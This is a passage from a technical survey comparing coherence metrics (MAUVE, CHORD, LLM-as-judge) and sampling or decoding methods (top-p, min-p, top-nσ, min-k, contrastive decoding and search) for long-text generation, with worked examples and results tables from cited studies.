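Many embedding models also ignore the end of a long text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five common ones that by default cut off their input after 75 to 256 tokens. At those settings, none of them can detect drift that begins after token 300 of a story.

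MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced, compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. It takes account of text that people would be unlikely to write, such as loops, and of human-like text that the model can't produce, for example because of truncation. The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn every text into an embedding, using GPT-2 Large in the original version.
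2. Group all the embeddings into clusters of similar texts.
3. Find the share of the human texts, P, and of the generated texts, Q, in each cluster.
4. Mix the two sets of shares, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculate KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R) for values of λ between 0 and 1.

Each λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c × KL(P‖R)), where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points, and it equals 1 only if the shares are identical. Mixing keeps both divergences finite even when one collection has no texts in some cluster.

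For example, suppose the human texts divide evenly between two clusters and the generated texts divide 80 to 20. At λ = ½, the mixture is 65 to 35, and the two divergences are 0.054 and 0.047. With c = 5, the point is (0.76, 0.79).

The score depends only on how many texts fall into each cluster, so a contradiction affects it only if it moves a text into a different cluster. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), He, Zhang and colleagues added errors to texts and found that MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings was insensitive to errors at the beginning or in the middle. MAUVE does fall as generated texts get longer. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) attributes this to growing incoherence, but other changes that come with length could also explain it.

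### Testing the scores on damaged text

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that clusters of the kind MAUVE uses are sensitive to damaged syntax or coherence, but not to several superficial changes. This seems to support MAUVE as a measure of coherence, though a useful score must also change more when text is damaged than when it is harmlessly reworded.

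Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested this with 500 human passages of 100 to 400 words. They made versions with contradictions, topic drift and other faults, along with paraphrases that kept the meaning. The table shows how much each score changed, in standard deviations of its normal variation between samples of human text:

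| Score | Paraphrase | Contradiction | Topic drift | Sentences reordered | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 46.9 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 18.9 | 24.5 | 1.1 |
| MAUVE with ELECTRA | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 72.5 |
| MiniLM embeddings | −0.3 | 0.0 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| CHORD | 6.0 | 84.3 | 79.7 | 358 | 740 |

MAUVE scores computed with GPT-2 embeddings changed about as much for a harmless paraphrase as for a contradiction, and hardly changed when words were shuffled. Switching the embeddings to ELECTRA fixed the problem with shuffled words but not the one with contradictions. MiniLM embeddings, which Liu and colleagues compared without clustering, detected topic drift but missed contradictions and changes of order.

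Liu and colleagues compute their own score, CHORD, by prompting a large language model to sum up each passage in one word, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas". They use the model's internal state just before it answers as the passage's embedding, then measure the distance between the human and generated collections. CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage in the study, but the damage was artificial and at its most severe in these results. The score also applies to a collection, so it can't identify which text is incoherent.

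Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with 3,240 human judgements collected by Pillutla and colleagues, in which people chose between pairs of texts from eight combinations of GPT-2 size and decoding rule. When people judged which text made more sense, CHORD's ranking of the eight combinations had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.93 for MAUVE with ELECTRA, 0.88 for perplexity and −0.19 for MAUVE with GPT-2. Pillutla and colleagues had found that MAUVE agreed well with people, and Liu and colleagues attributed their different result to MAUVE's sensitivity to the length of text it covers. With only eight combinations to rank, a few changes of position can alter a correlation a lot.

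The MAUVE score was 0.77 for 512-token texts generated by GPT-2 Large with top-p sampling, compared with 0.95 for a fresh sample of human text. Measured by CHORD, the top-p texts were more than 100 times as far from human writing as the fresh human sample was. Part of that distance may come from style, since CHORD can't separate style from coherence in real generated text.

### Language models as judges

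Researchers increasingly have a language model read the text and give it a score. A prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the model to consider logical flow, structure, consistency of argument, organisation and readability. The model then writes a short explanation and gives a coherence score from 1 to 5. Another method skips the explanation and averages the five possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them:

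score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

For very long texts, such as the 16,000-token texts in some tests, researchers have the judge score one window of text at a time. This can show whether quality declines, but it misses conflicts between windows. For example, a character could die in one window and be alive in a later one, and both windows could get full marks. A 16,000-token text split into 1,000-token windows has 16 windows, and conflicts could occur within any of the 120 pairs of windows.

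The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that language models used as judges rank story-writing systems much as people do, but their agreement with people on single stories is moderate to weak. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) tested three such judges on 200 stories. The best, Gemini-3-Flash, had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human raters, while the average human rater had a correlation of 0.40 with the other two. Gemini was therefore about as good as one more human rater, on a task where human raters themselves differ. Gemini's lowest correlation, 0.34, was for whether a story was logical, the criterion closest to consistency.

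How well automatic scores agree with human ratings also depends on who the raters are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used 1,600 short news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated separately. Coherence scores from an automatic judge based on Qwen2.5-32B had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' average and 0.03 with the crowd workers' average. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better, with a correlation of 0.04.

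Each crowd worker's coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended mainly on which article a summary came from, and hardly at all on which system wrote it. Raters can therefore agree without measuring the quality a researcher wants to compare. The experts had an advantage because they saw each other's scores before a second round of rating. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the gap between the experts and the crowd workers.

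The crowd workers in the story study agreed much less with each other, but their average coherence ratings did change with p.

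## Experiments with other cut-off rules

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to top-p since 2019. If top-p's choice of tokens causes drift, a better cut-off rule should reduce it, even with the same model still writing one token at a time. Comparing rules is one of the most direct ways to find out how much of the failure comes from top-p. However, most of the comparisons test how well the rules work at high temperatures, where the usual failure is word salad rather than drift.

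### What each rule keeps

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, argue that people avoid words that are much more or much less predictable than the context leads readers to expect. Top-p always keeps the most likely token, even where a person would write something more informative, and the paper links very predictable words to dull, repetitive text. Locally typical sampling compares each token's information content, −log P(x), with the average for that step, which is the entropy H. It ranks tokens by the gap

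|−log P(x) − H|

and keeps those with the smallest gaps until their total probability reaches a threshold τ.

This can rule out the most likely token. Take the earlier example of seven tokens with probabilities 0.45, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which has an entropy of 1.50 nats. The second token's information content is 1.39 nats, the closest to 1.50, so with τ = 0.2 the rule keeps only that token. With τ = 0.9, the rule keeps the same four tokens as top-p.

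Hewitt and colleagues designed eta-sampling to stop top-p from cutting good alternatives when one token dominates. Following from their view of a model as a mixture of true and smoothing distributions, it keeps every token with a probability above

η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−H))

With ε = 0.0009, the first term applies in most contexts and keeps any token with a probability above that value. When the entropy exceeds 3.5 nats, the second term applies and lowers the minimum probability for flat distributions, in which many good words each have a low probability.

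The other five rules mainly address temperature. They are min-p (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, *Turning Up the Heat*, 2024), top-nσ (*Top-nσ*, 2024), top-H (*Top-H Decoding*, 2025), p-less (*p-less Sampling*, 2025) and min-k (Ding, Li and colleagues, *Min-k Sampling*, 2026).

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p | Those with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, such as 0.1 | Top-p admits very unlikely tokens at high temperatures |
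| Top-H | The likeliest, until the entropy of the rescaled set reaches a set share of the full entropy, such as 0.4 | Top-p takes too little account of the model's confidence |
| P-less | Those at least as likely as two random draws are to match, Σ P(x)² | A value of p that suits one temperature may not suit another |
| Top-nσ | Those whose raw score is within n standard deviations of the highest | Top-p's candidate set grows with temperature |
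| Min-k | Those above the steepest drop near the top of the ranked scores | The same, and top-nσ's standard deviation depends on thousands of irrelevant tokens |

Temperature changes the distance from the top score and the standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Min-k has the same property. It ranks the scores l₁, l₂, … from highest to lowest, calculates

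wᵢ = (lᵢ − lᵢ₊₁) / (highest score − lowest score) × 1/i

and cuts after the rank i with the largest wᵢ. The factor 1/i gives more weight to drops near the top. A fallback keeps extra tokens when all the scores are nearly equal.

In the seven-token example, the min-p cut-off with a fraction of 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so the fifth token barely passes. For top-nσ, the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as raw scores. The highest is −0.80 and the standard deviation is 1.04, so the cut-off for n = 1 is −0.80 − 1.04 = −1.84. Only the first two tokens pass, since the second scores −1.39 and the third −2.12.

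| Rule | Tokens kept at temperature 1 | Tokens kept at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 5 | 7 |
| P-less | 1 | 2 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 2 | 2 |

The example's seven-token vocabulary greatly understates how much top-p's candidate set can grow with temperature. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines one step of a science-fiction story generated by Llama-3.1-8B. The top token had a probability of 0.45 and the entropy was 1.43 nats, both close to the example's values. When the temperature rose from 1 to 2, top-p's candidate set grew from 4 tokens to 51,845, while min-p's grew from 4 to 8 and top-nσ's stayed at 3.

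At high temperatures, top-p can keep many unlikely tokens that min-p excludes. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, so each has a probability of one in a million. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the top token has a weight of 0.95 and each of the others 0.001, but the others total 100, which gives them about 99% of the probability. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps one token at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. Min-p still keeps one, because each of the others is only about a thousandth as likely as the top token.

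Min-p also filters out fewer unlikely tokens as the temperature rises. At temperature T, a min-p fraction of 0.1 keeps every token whose original probability was at least 0.1^T of the top token's, which is 1% at temperature 2 and 0.1% at temperature 3.

### The developers' own trials

*Top-H Decoding* reports that a language model judge rated text generated with its rule as coherent even at higher temperatures. *p-less Sampling* reports tests on three models and five datasets of maths, logic and creative writing. P-less performed well across the temperatures tested, while the other methods got significantly worse as the temperature rose. *Top-nσ* reports that Llama-3-8B maintained its accuracy at temperatures up to 3.

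Ding and colleagues went up to temperature 10. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems, which are grade-school maths questions, that Llama-3-8B answered correctly:

| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 76 | 47 | 3 | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 75 | 63 | 29 | 0 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 75 | 74 | 73 | 74 |
| Min-k | 77 | 77 | 76 | 75 |

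At temperature 1, the four rules score within two points of each other. The model also matters a great deal at high temperatures. Qwen3-4B with top-p still got 92% right at temperature 3.

Four native English speakers compared 200 pairs of texts from min-k and top-nσ. They preferred min-k in 75 cases and top-nσ in 67, and called the other 58 ties, so the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison did not include top-p.

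### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues tested min-p mainly with Mistral 7B, on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. These are some of the accuracy figures, in percent:

| Test | Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Top-p | 25.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | Min-p | 25.9 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
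| GSM8K | Top-p | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | Min-p | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Min-p's score of 24.6% at temperature 3 suggests that the model still gave readable answers, but not that it could still reason. On GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps, accuracy still collapsed with min-p, but at a higher temperature.

The team also had 54 people rate stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, and concluded that min-p consistently beat top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the data and disagreed. They found that the team had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling without truncation. Using the higher-diversity settings, they tested whether min-p beat top-p and untruncated sampling on each measure at each of three temperatures. Of these 12 comparisons,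 5 were statistically significant on their own. After a correction for running 12 tests, none of the comparisons with top-p was significant, and only one with untruncated sampling was, at temperature 3.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K, in base and instruction-tuned versions, at 31 temperatures. For each rule, they tried the same number of settings and took the best score. Min-p did no better than the others. With a different prompt format, it scored highest for 2 of 12 models. In the min-p paper's evaluation with a model as judge, they found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p. The paper had also reported the better of two scores for min-p and the worse of two for top-p.

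Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing scores, and the revised paper reports top-p's better score, a win rate of 50.4% against min-p's 52.0%. They also ran a second human study, with complete stories and a more typical range of settings for top-p, and say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that, in the new data, min-p led only at settings where every rule scored lower than it could at other settings, so a user who wanted the best text would not choose them.

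Part of the disagreement is about how to compare the rules. Nguyen and colleagues compare them at the same temperature, because users often fix the temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the best result each rule can reach, which matters more for a user who is free to lower the temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues still accept that the data weakly suggest that min-p helps at high temperatures.

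### Candidate sets in current models

Roush and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 29 instruction-tuned open models of 1 to 122 billion parameters. Three of the five authors had also proposed min-p, although top-nσ did best in their results. Their software recorded how many tokens each rule kept at every step. The table gives the medians for the first 2,048 tokens of stories by ten of the models:

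| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Steps with only one candidate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 | 46% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 0% |
| Top-H, 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 54 | 62% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 59% |
| P-less | 1 | 1 | 21 | 93% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% |

The median doesn't show how much the number of tokens kept by top-p varied between steps. At temperature 1, top-p kept two tokens or fewer on at least half of the steps, but the mean was 73 because it kept many low-ranked tokens whenever the model was uncertain. The p-less set also grew with temperature, although *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) describes p-less as keeping the same tokens at every temperature. The p-less cut-off depends on probabilities that temperature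 has already changed, so the set can grow, as it did in the seven-token example.

Text was generally worse when the rule kept more tokens. Across 133 combinations of rule, setting and temperature, the typical number of tokens kept had a rank correlation of −0.77 with a judge's quality scores. Many of the largest sets came from high temperatures, so the correlation doesn't show that keeping fewer tokens would improve text at temperature 1.

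Coding agents show the collapse without a judge. Roush and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B try to fix 100 real software issues and used the projects' own tests to check each fix. At temperature 1, the model fixed between 33 and 37 issues with every rule. At temperature 2, it fixed 51 with top-nσ, 50 with P-less, 16 with min-p, and none with top-p, top-k or Top-H. The top-p agents failed before the quality of their plans could matter, because they wrote several malformed commands within their first few turns, and one stray character can make a command unreadable.

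Gemma-4-31B was an exception. Top-p still kept a median of one token at temperature 1.5, and the model's coding results did not differ significantly between cut-off rules. Roush and colleagues suspect that a limit on Gemma's raw scores keeps its distributions peaked, but they did not test this separately.

### Stories of 16,000 tokens

To see where long text goes wrong, Roush and colleagues had the ten models write novels from eight premises. In one, a maintenance engineer discovers that a spaceship's navigation AI has been secretly changing course for three hundred years. The researchers disabled the end marker, so every text ran to 16,000 tokens. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored separate windows of about 1,500 tokens from 1 to 10. Each cell shows the average score for the first window and then for the last:

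| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Texts ending in a loop at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 4.0, 2.5 | 1.1, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 41% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 5.2, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.2 | 1.0, 1.0 | 95% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 5.2, 2.7 | 3.2, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.2 | 56% |
| Top-H, 0.4 | 4.8, 2.6 | 4.5, 2.2 | 1.8, 1.1 | 97% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 5.2, 2.5 | 5.3, 2.4 | 3.8, 1.6 | 97% |
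| P-less | 4.8, 2.6 | 5.2, 2.6 | 3.6, 1.9 | 99% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 5.2, 2.5 | 5.2, 2.5 | 5.1, 2.4 | 100% |

At temperature 2, top-p produces word salad from the first window, while top-nσ scores almost the same as at temperature 1. At temperature 1, the choice of truncation rule hardly matters, since scores fall from about 5 to about 2.5 under all of them. Greedy decoding shows a similar fall, from 4.8 to 2.5, even though it always picks the most likely token. Removing more of the tail therefore does not stop the decline.

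However, most of these texts ended in loops, which are a different failure from drift. Top-p nearly eliminated loops in GPT-2's passages of up to 200 tokens, but these texts were much longer and the models could not end them. When Roush and colleagues let the models stop and then prompted them to continue, only half of the top-p texts looped, and their average score fell from 5.6 to 4.2. Under full sampling, 4% looped and the average score rose from 4.2 to 4.4. This suggests that loops account for much of the decline.

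Another test suggests that the text had problems besides loops. When the team penalized repeated sequences, the share of texts ending in a loop at temperature 1 fell from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%. The text became more varied, but its quality scores changed by no more than 0.2 points, which suggests that these models could not write good text at that length under any of the rules. Six newer models scored higher at the start, at about 7 with most rules, but still fell to about 4.

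The scores also depend on the judgement of a model, gpt-oss-120b, which was one of the ten models that wrote the stories. A second judge from another developer gave similar averages, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But both judges scored each window by itself, so they missed contradictions between windows. The team did not ask people to rate the stories.

### Applying temperature after truncation

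High temperature could damage text by letting bad tokens into the candidate set, or by making the less likely tokens already in the set too common. Truncating before applying temperature separates these effects, because temperature then can't add tokens to the set and only changes how often the sampler draws each one. Three widely used programs for running models, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, apply temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first.

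Roush and colleagues compared the two orders with four models and stories of 8,000 tokens. These are the average quality scores:

| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2, applied first | Temperature 2, applied last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Top-H, 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| P-less | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

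When temperature was applied last, Top-H, min-p and P-less recovered completely and kept those scores even at temperature 3. So for these rules, the collapse came from the extra tokens. Top-p recovered only partly. At temperature 1, its set already contains many tail tokens on uncertain steps, and a higher temperature makes the sampler draw them more often.

At temperature 1, though, top-p scored as well as the stricter rules, despite those tail tokens. Any harm they do at that setting is too small for this test to detect.

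### When truncation improves accuracy

Developers mostly recommend default temperatures between 0.6 and 1. La Rosa therefore tested thirteen open models at 0.7, 1 and 1.3, on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Without truncation, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10.

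In the six fragile models, the share of MMLU-Pro outputs that were wrong because they ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that stated a wrong answer did not rise. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label a sample of the outputs without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. It labelled every sampled Llama-3.1 output that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 as degenerate. At 0.7, it described the outputs that hit the limit as coherent but cut short.

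Truncation helped where this collapse had begun. In the fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, every rule improved accuracy at temperature 1.3, and the best one restored it to within six points of its level at 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B had already lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro at temperature 1, where min-p and top-nσ each raised its score by about 11 points. But in the six robust models in the same comparison, no rule beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1. The largest difference was 3.3 points, and statistical analysis ruled out a gain of more than 9.

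Post-training also made a difference. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro while Llama lost 38. A weakness that looks like the sampler's fault can therefore depend heavily on the model. La Rosa's tests used only 50 questions per task. A typical MMLU-Pro answer was about 400 tokens long, so the tests can't show what happens over many pages.

### Drift at ordinary temperatures

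Few trials compare cut-off rules on long, open-ended text at ordinary temperatures. Roush and colleagues used 75 writing prompts that asked for at least 2,000 words, and let nine models generate until they stopped on their own. They counted a text as healthy if it didn't end in a loop and every window shown to the judge scored at least 6 for coherence. At temperature 1, between 90% and 93% of the texts were healthy under every cut-off rule, compared with 78% under full sampling. Cutting the tail helped, but the choice of rule made little difference. The judge again missed contradictions between windows.

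Some other cut-off rules have scored higher than top-p in some tests. When models read up to 120,000 tokens and then reasoned about a question, they got 39.5% of answers right with top-nσ and 36.6% with top-p at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, the gap narrowed to 0.6 points. Ding and colleagues had a model compare creative writing sampled with min-k and with top-p against greedy text. At temperature 1, min-k's win rate with Llama-3-8B was 58.6%, against 49.6% for top-p, but with Qwen3-4B the two were 1.4 points apart. Neither test measured whether a long text kept to its subject.

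Meister and colleagues had crowd workers rate 200 stories per rule, written by GPT-2 Large after further training on stories. Each score averaged ratings of fluency, coherence and interest on a scale of 1 to 5. Locally typical sampling scored 4.15 at its best setting, top-p with p = 0.95 scored 4.13, and stories by people scored 4.12, each with a standard error of 0.02. Since the ratings didn't distinguish GPT-2's stories from human ones, they probably couldn't detect a modest difference in drift either. Locally typical sampling had a clearer advantage in repetition, which stayed near the human level over a wide range of settings.

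Hewitt and colleagues came closest to measuring drift. They showed people the first 35 tokens of a document and the last 70 tokens of each of two versions, both at least 900 tokens long, and asked which ending could more reasonably belong to the same document. Leaving out the middle meant that readers didn't have to keep a long text in mind. With text from GPT-2 Large, readers preferred eta-sampling's ending 159 times and top-p's 118 times, a statistically significant difference, and rated the two equal 17 times.

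This is direct evidence that a different cut-off rule can help a text stay connected to its opening, but the test was difficult for readers. In a smaller comparison, they chose the real document's ending over top-p's by only 56 to 43. They also could not see contradictions in the middle. Repetition may also explain the result, because in a separate test GPT-2 Large escaped from loops more often with eta-sampling than with top-p. Some readers may have rejected top-p's endings because the text repeated itself, not because it had drifted from the opening, and the preference counts don't separate these reasons.

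## Experiments with decoding that compares models or looks ahead

Every cut-off rule works from a single set of next-token probabilities, but other decoding methods use more information. Some compare the model with a weaker one, or with the same model given less of the text. Others check candidates against earlier steps or estimate what would follow them. Most leave the model unchanged, so if they reduce drift, part of the failure must come from how top-p uses the model's probabilities.

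### Contrastive decoding

Small models repeat themselves, drift and contradict themselves more than large ones. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, use this difference. Their method favours tokens that a large model, the expert, finds much more likely than a small one, the amateur. It has three steps:

1. Keep every token whose probability under the expert is at least 0.1 of the top token's. This is the same cut-off as min-p with a fraction of 0.1.
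2. Score each remaining token x by log P_expert(x) − log P_amateur(x).
3. Use beam search, here with a width of 5, to look for the continuation with the highest total score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the whale report the expert gives "calves" and "colonies" a probability of 0.04 each, while the amateur gives "calves" 0.01 and "colonies" 0.04. The method scores "calves" at log(0.04/0.01) = 1.39 and "colonies" at log(0.04/0.04) = 0, whereas top-p treats the two tokens alike.

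In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the expert gives much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which already appear in the text. Greedy decoding picks them and loops, while sampling may pick a nonsensical word such as "Washington". The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1, but contrastive decoding scores it much higher than the alternatives.

The cut-off in the first step prevents two kinds of mistake. The first is choosing an absurd token because the amateur gives it a much lower probability than the expert does. In the same context, "NetMessage" has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur, so its score is 10.6, far above that of "1961". The second is rejecting an obvious token because both models give it a high probability. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into two tokens, "unic" and "orn", and both models give "orn" a probability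 of about 0.99 after "unic". Its score is only 0.0006, so many bad tokens would beat it if the cut-off didn't exclude them. When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

They tested the method on news, Wikipedia articles and stories, with 32-word prompts and 256-token continuations. The experts were GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and each had the smallest model of its family as its amateur. Crowd workers compared the results with top-p text (p = 0.95) from the expert. The table shows how often they preferred each method, with the remaining answers being ties:

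| Text | Expert | More coherent: contrastive, top-p | More fluent: contrastive, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 XL | 71%, 25% | 58%, 30% |
| News | OPT-13B | 59%, 20% | 52%, 36% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 XL | 71%, 20% | 55%, 37% |
| Wikipedia | OPT-13B | 56%, 24% | 42%, 38% |
| Stories | GPT-2 XL | 64%, 32% | 40%, 49% |
| Stories | OPT-13B | 62%, 28% | 45%, 26% |

On average, readers chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as top-p for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Its text was somewhat less varied. For stories generated with GPT-2 XL, its n-gram diversity score was 0.83, compared with 0.94 for top-p. The gap was smaller with OPT-13B, at 0.89 compared with 0.93.

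One prompt was a sentence about a 1991 version of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The top-p continuation starts with the game's setting, switches to an email header, and ends with "you were a great singer". The contrastive continuation stays on the topic of the game, its levels and its relation to other titles, but it wrongly describes the 1991 game as a successor to *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, which came out in 1994.

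### Better scores or less randomness?

Contrastive decoding changes how tokens are scored and also replaces random draws with a search, so either change could explain the improvement. To separate the two, Li and colleagues also tried sampling from the contrastive scores. They measured how similar each continuation's embedding was to the prompt's. For Wikipedia text from GPT-2 XL, the similarity was 0.69 with search, 0.68 with sampling from the contrastive scores, and 0.57 with top-p. On this measure, nearly all the improvement came from the scores. Readers saw a larger difference between search and sampling from the contrastive scores. They judged search more coherent by 54% to 42% with GPT-2 XL and by 47% to 37% with OPT-13B.

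Using a larger model alone barely raised the similarity. With sampling, it was 0.56 for GPT-2 XL and 0.57 for the much larger GPT-3 Davinci. But text can also score high by staying with the prompt's wording. Greedy decoding scored 0.62 on the same Wikipedia prompts, although its output was mostly loops.

The contrastive score is better for detecting loops than drift. On Wikipedia prompts, it averaged 0.21 per token for repetitive text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.62 for human text. Sampled and human text score so similarly that the score would be a poor test of whether a finished text is coherent, even though readers rated text more highly when it was used to choose tokens.

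### Contrastive search

Despite the similar name, contrastive search needs only one model. It penalises tokens that resemble something already in the text. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, take the k most likely tokens, typically between 3 and 10, and choose the one with the highest score:

score(v) = (1 − α) × P(v) − α × (highest similarity between v and any earlier token)

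The similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the two tokens in context. With α = 0.6, a token with a probability of 0.5 and a highest similarity of 0.9 scores 0.20 − 0.54 = −0.34. A token with a probability of 0.2 and a highest similarity of 0.4 scores 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16, so the method picks it over the first. Because the method chooses only from the top few tokens and never at random, an unlucky draw can't cause the text to start drifting.

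The penalty works only if the model represents different tokens differently. In the small GPT-2 model that Su and colleagues examined, the representations of tokens within a sentence had similarities above 0.95, so every candidate received almost the same penalty. They therefore trained the model further with an added loss that pushes the representations of different tokens apart.

Their main test used 32-token prompts from Wikipedia articles and 128-token continuations by GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Graders rated continuations of 200 prompts, and these were the averages:

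| Text | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, top-p | 2.92 | 3.32 |
| Ordinary training, contrastive search | 2.78 | 2.29 |
| Added loss, top-p | 2.96 | 3.34 |
| Added loss, contrastive search | 3.25 | 3.57 |
| Human | 3.70 | 3.71 |

On a model with ordinary training, contrastive search made the text worse, and about a third of the four-token sequences were repeats. Training with the added loss hardly changed the ratings of top-p text. In this experiment, contrastive search helped only on the model trained with the added loss, and together the two changes closed about 40% of the gap in coherence between top-p and human text.

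Other models can use contrastive search without the extra training. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su and Collier, 2022) studies how the method depends on the spread of a model's representations, and *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) applies it to an unmodified GPT-2 XL.

### Readers and MAUVE disagree

Su and Xu compared contrastive search with the contrastive decoding texts that Li and colleagues had released. Four native English speakers read pairs of continuations of 150 prompts and chose the one more likely to be human, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness. MAUVE gave the opposite ranking:

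| Text | Readers: search, decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5%, 29.5% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia | 65%, 33% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Stories | 67%, 32% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE doesn't accurately reflect human preferences, though they computed it on only the first 128 tokens of texts that ran to 256. Their conclusion is consistent with later tests, in which MAUVE failed to distinguish contradictions from paraphrases.

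Readers judged three qualities at once, so their choices don't measure drift directly. In the example Su and Xu print, a news report on drone strikes in Libya, repetition was part of the reason for preferring contrastive search. Contrastive decoding stayed on the subject but kept repeating "The Pentagon" and "The drones would likely". Su and Xu also didn't ask readers to compare contrastive search with top-p. They infer that readers would prefer contrastive search, because readers in Li and colleagues' trial preferred contrastive decoding to top-p. That is likely but not certain, since the two trials used different readers and questions.

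Two automatic measures, both called "coherence", also rank contrastive decoding and contrastive search in opposite orders. On Li and colleagues' measure, the similarity of embeddings, contrastive decoding scored higher on news (0.69 against 0.62). On Su and Xu's, the average log probability under another model, contrastive search scored higher (−1.39 against −2.16). The difference may be partly due to the texts, because Su and Xu could not reproduce Li and colleagues' figures for contrastive search and generated new texts.

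*GUARD* (2025) combines contrastive search with a penalty on frequent tokens and adjusts the balance between coherence and diversity according to the model's short-term and long-term uncertainty. It reports improvements over established methods in human and automated evaluations across several open models, but leaves combining the method with supervised fine-tuned models to future work.

### Comparing long and short context

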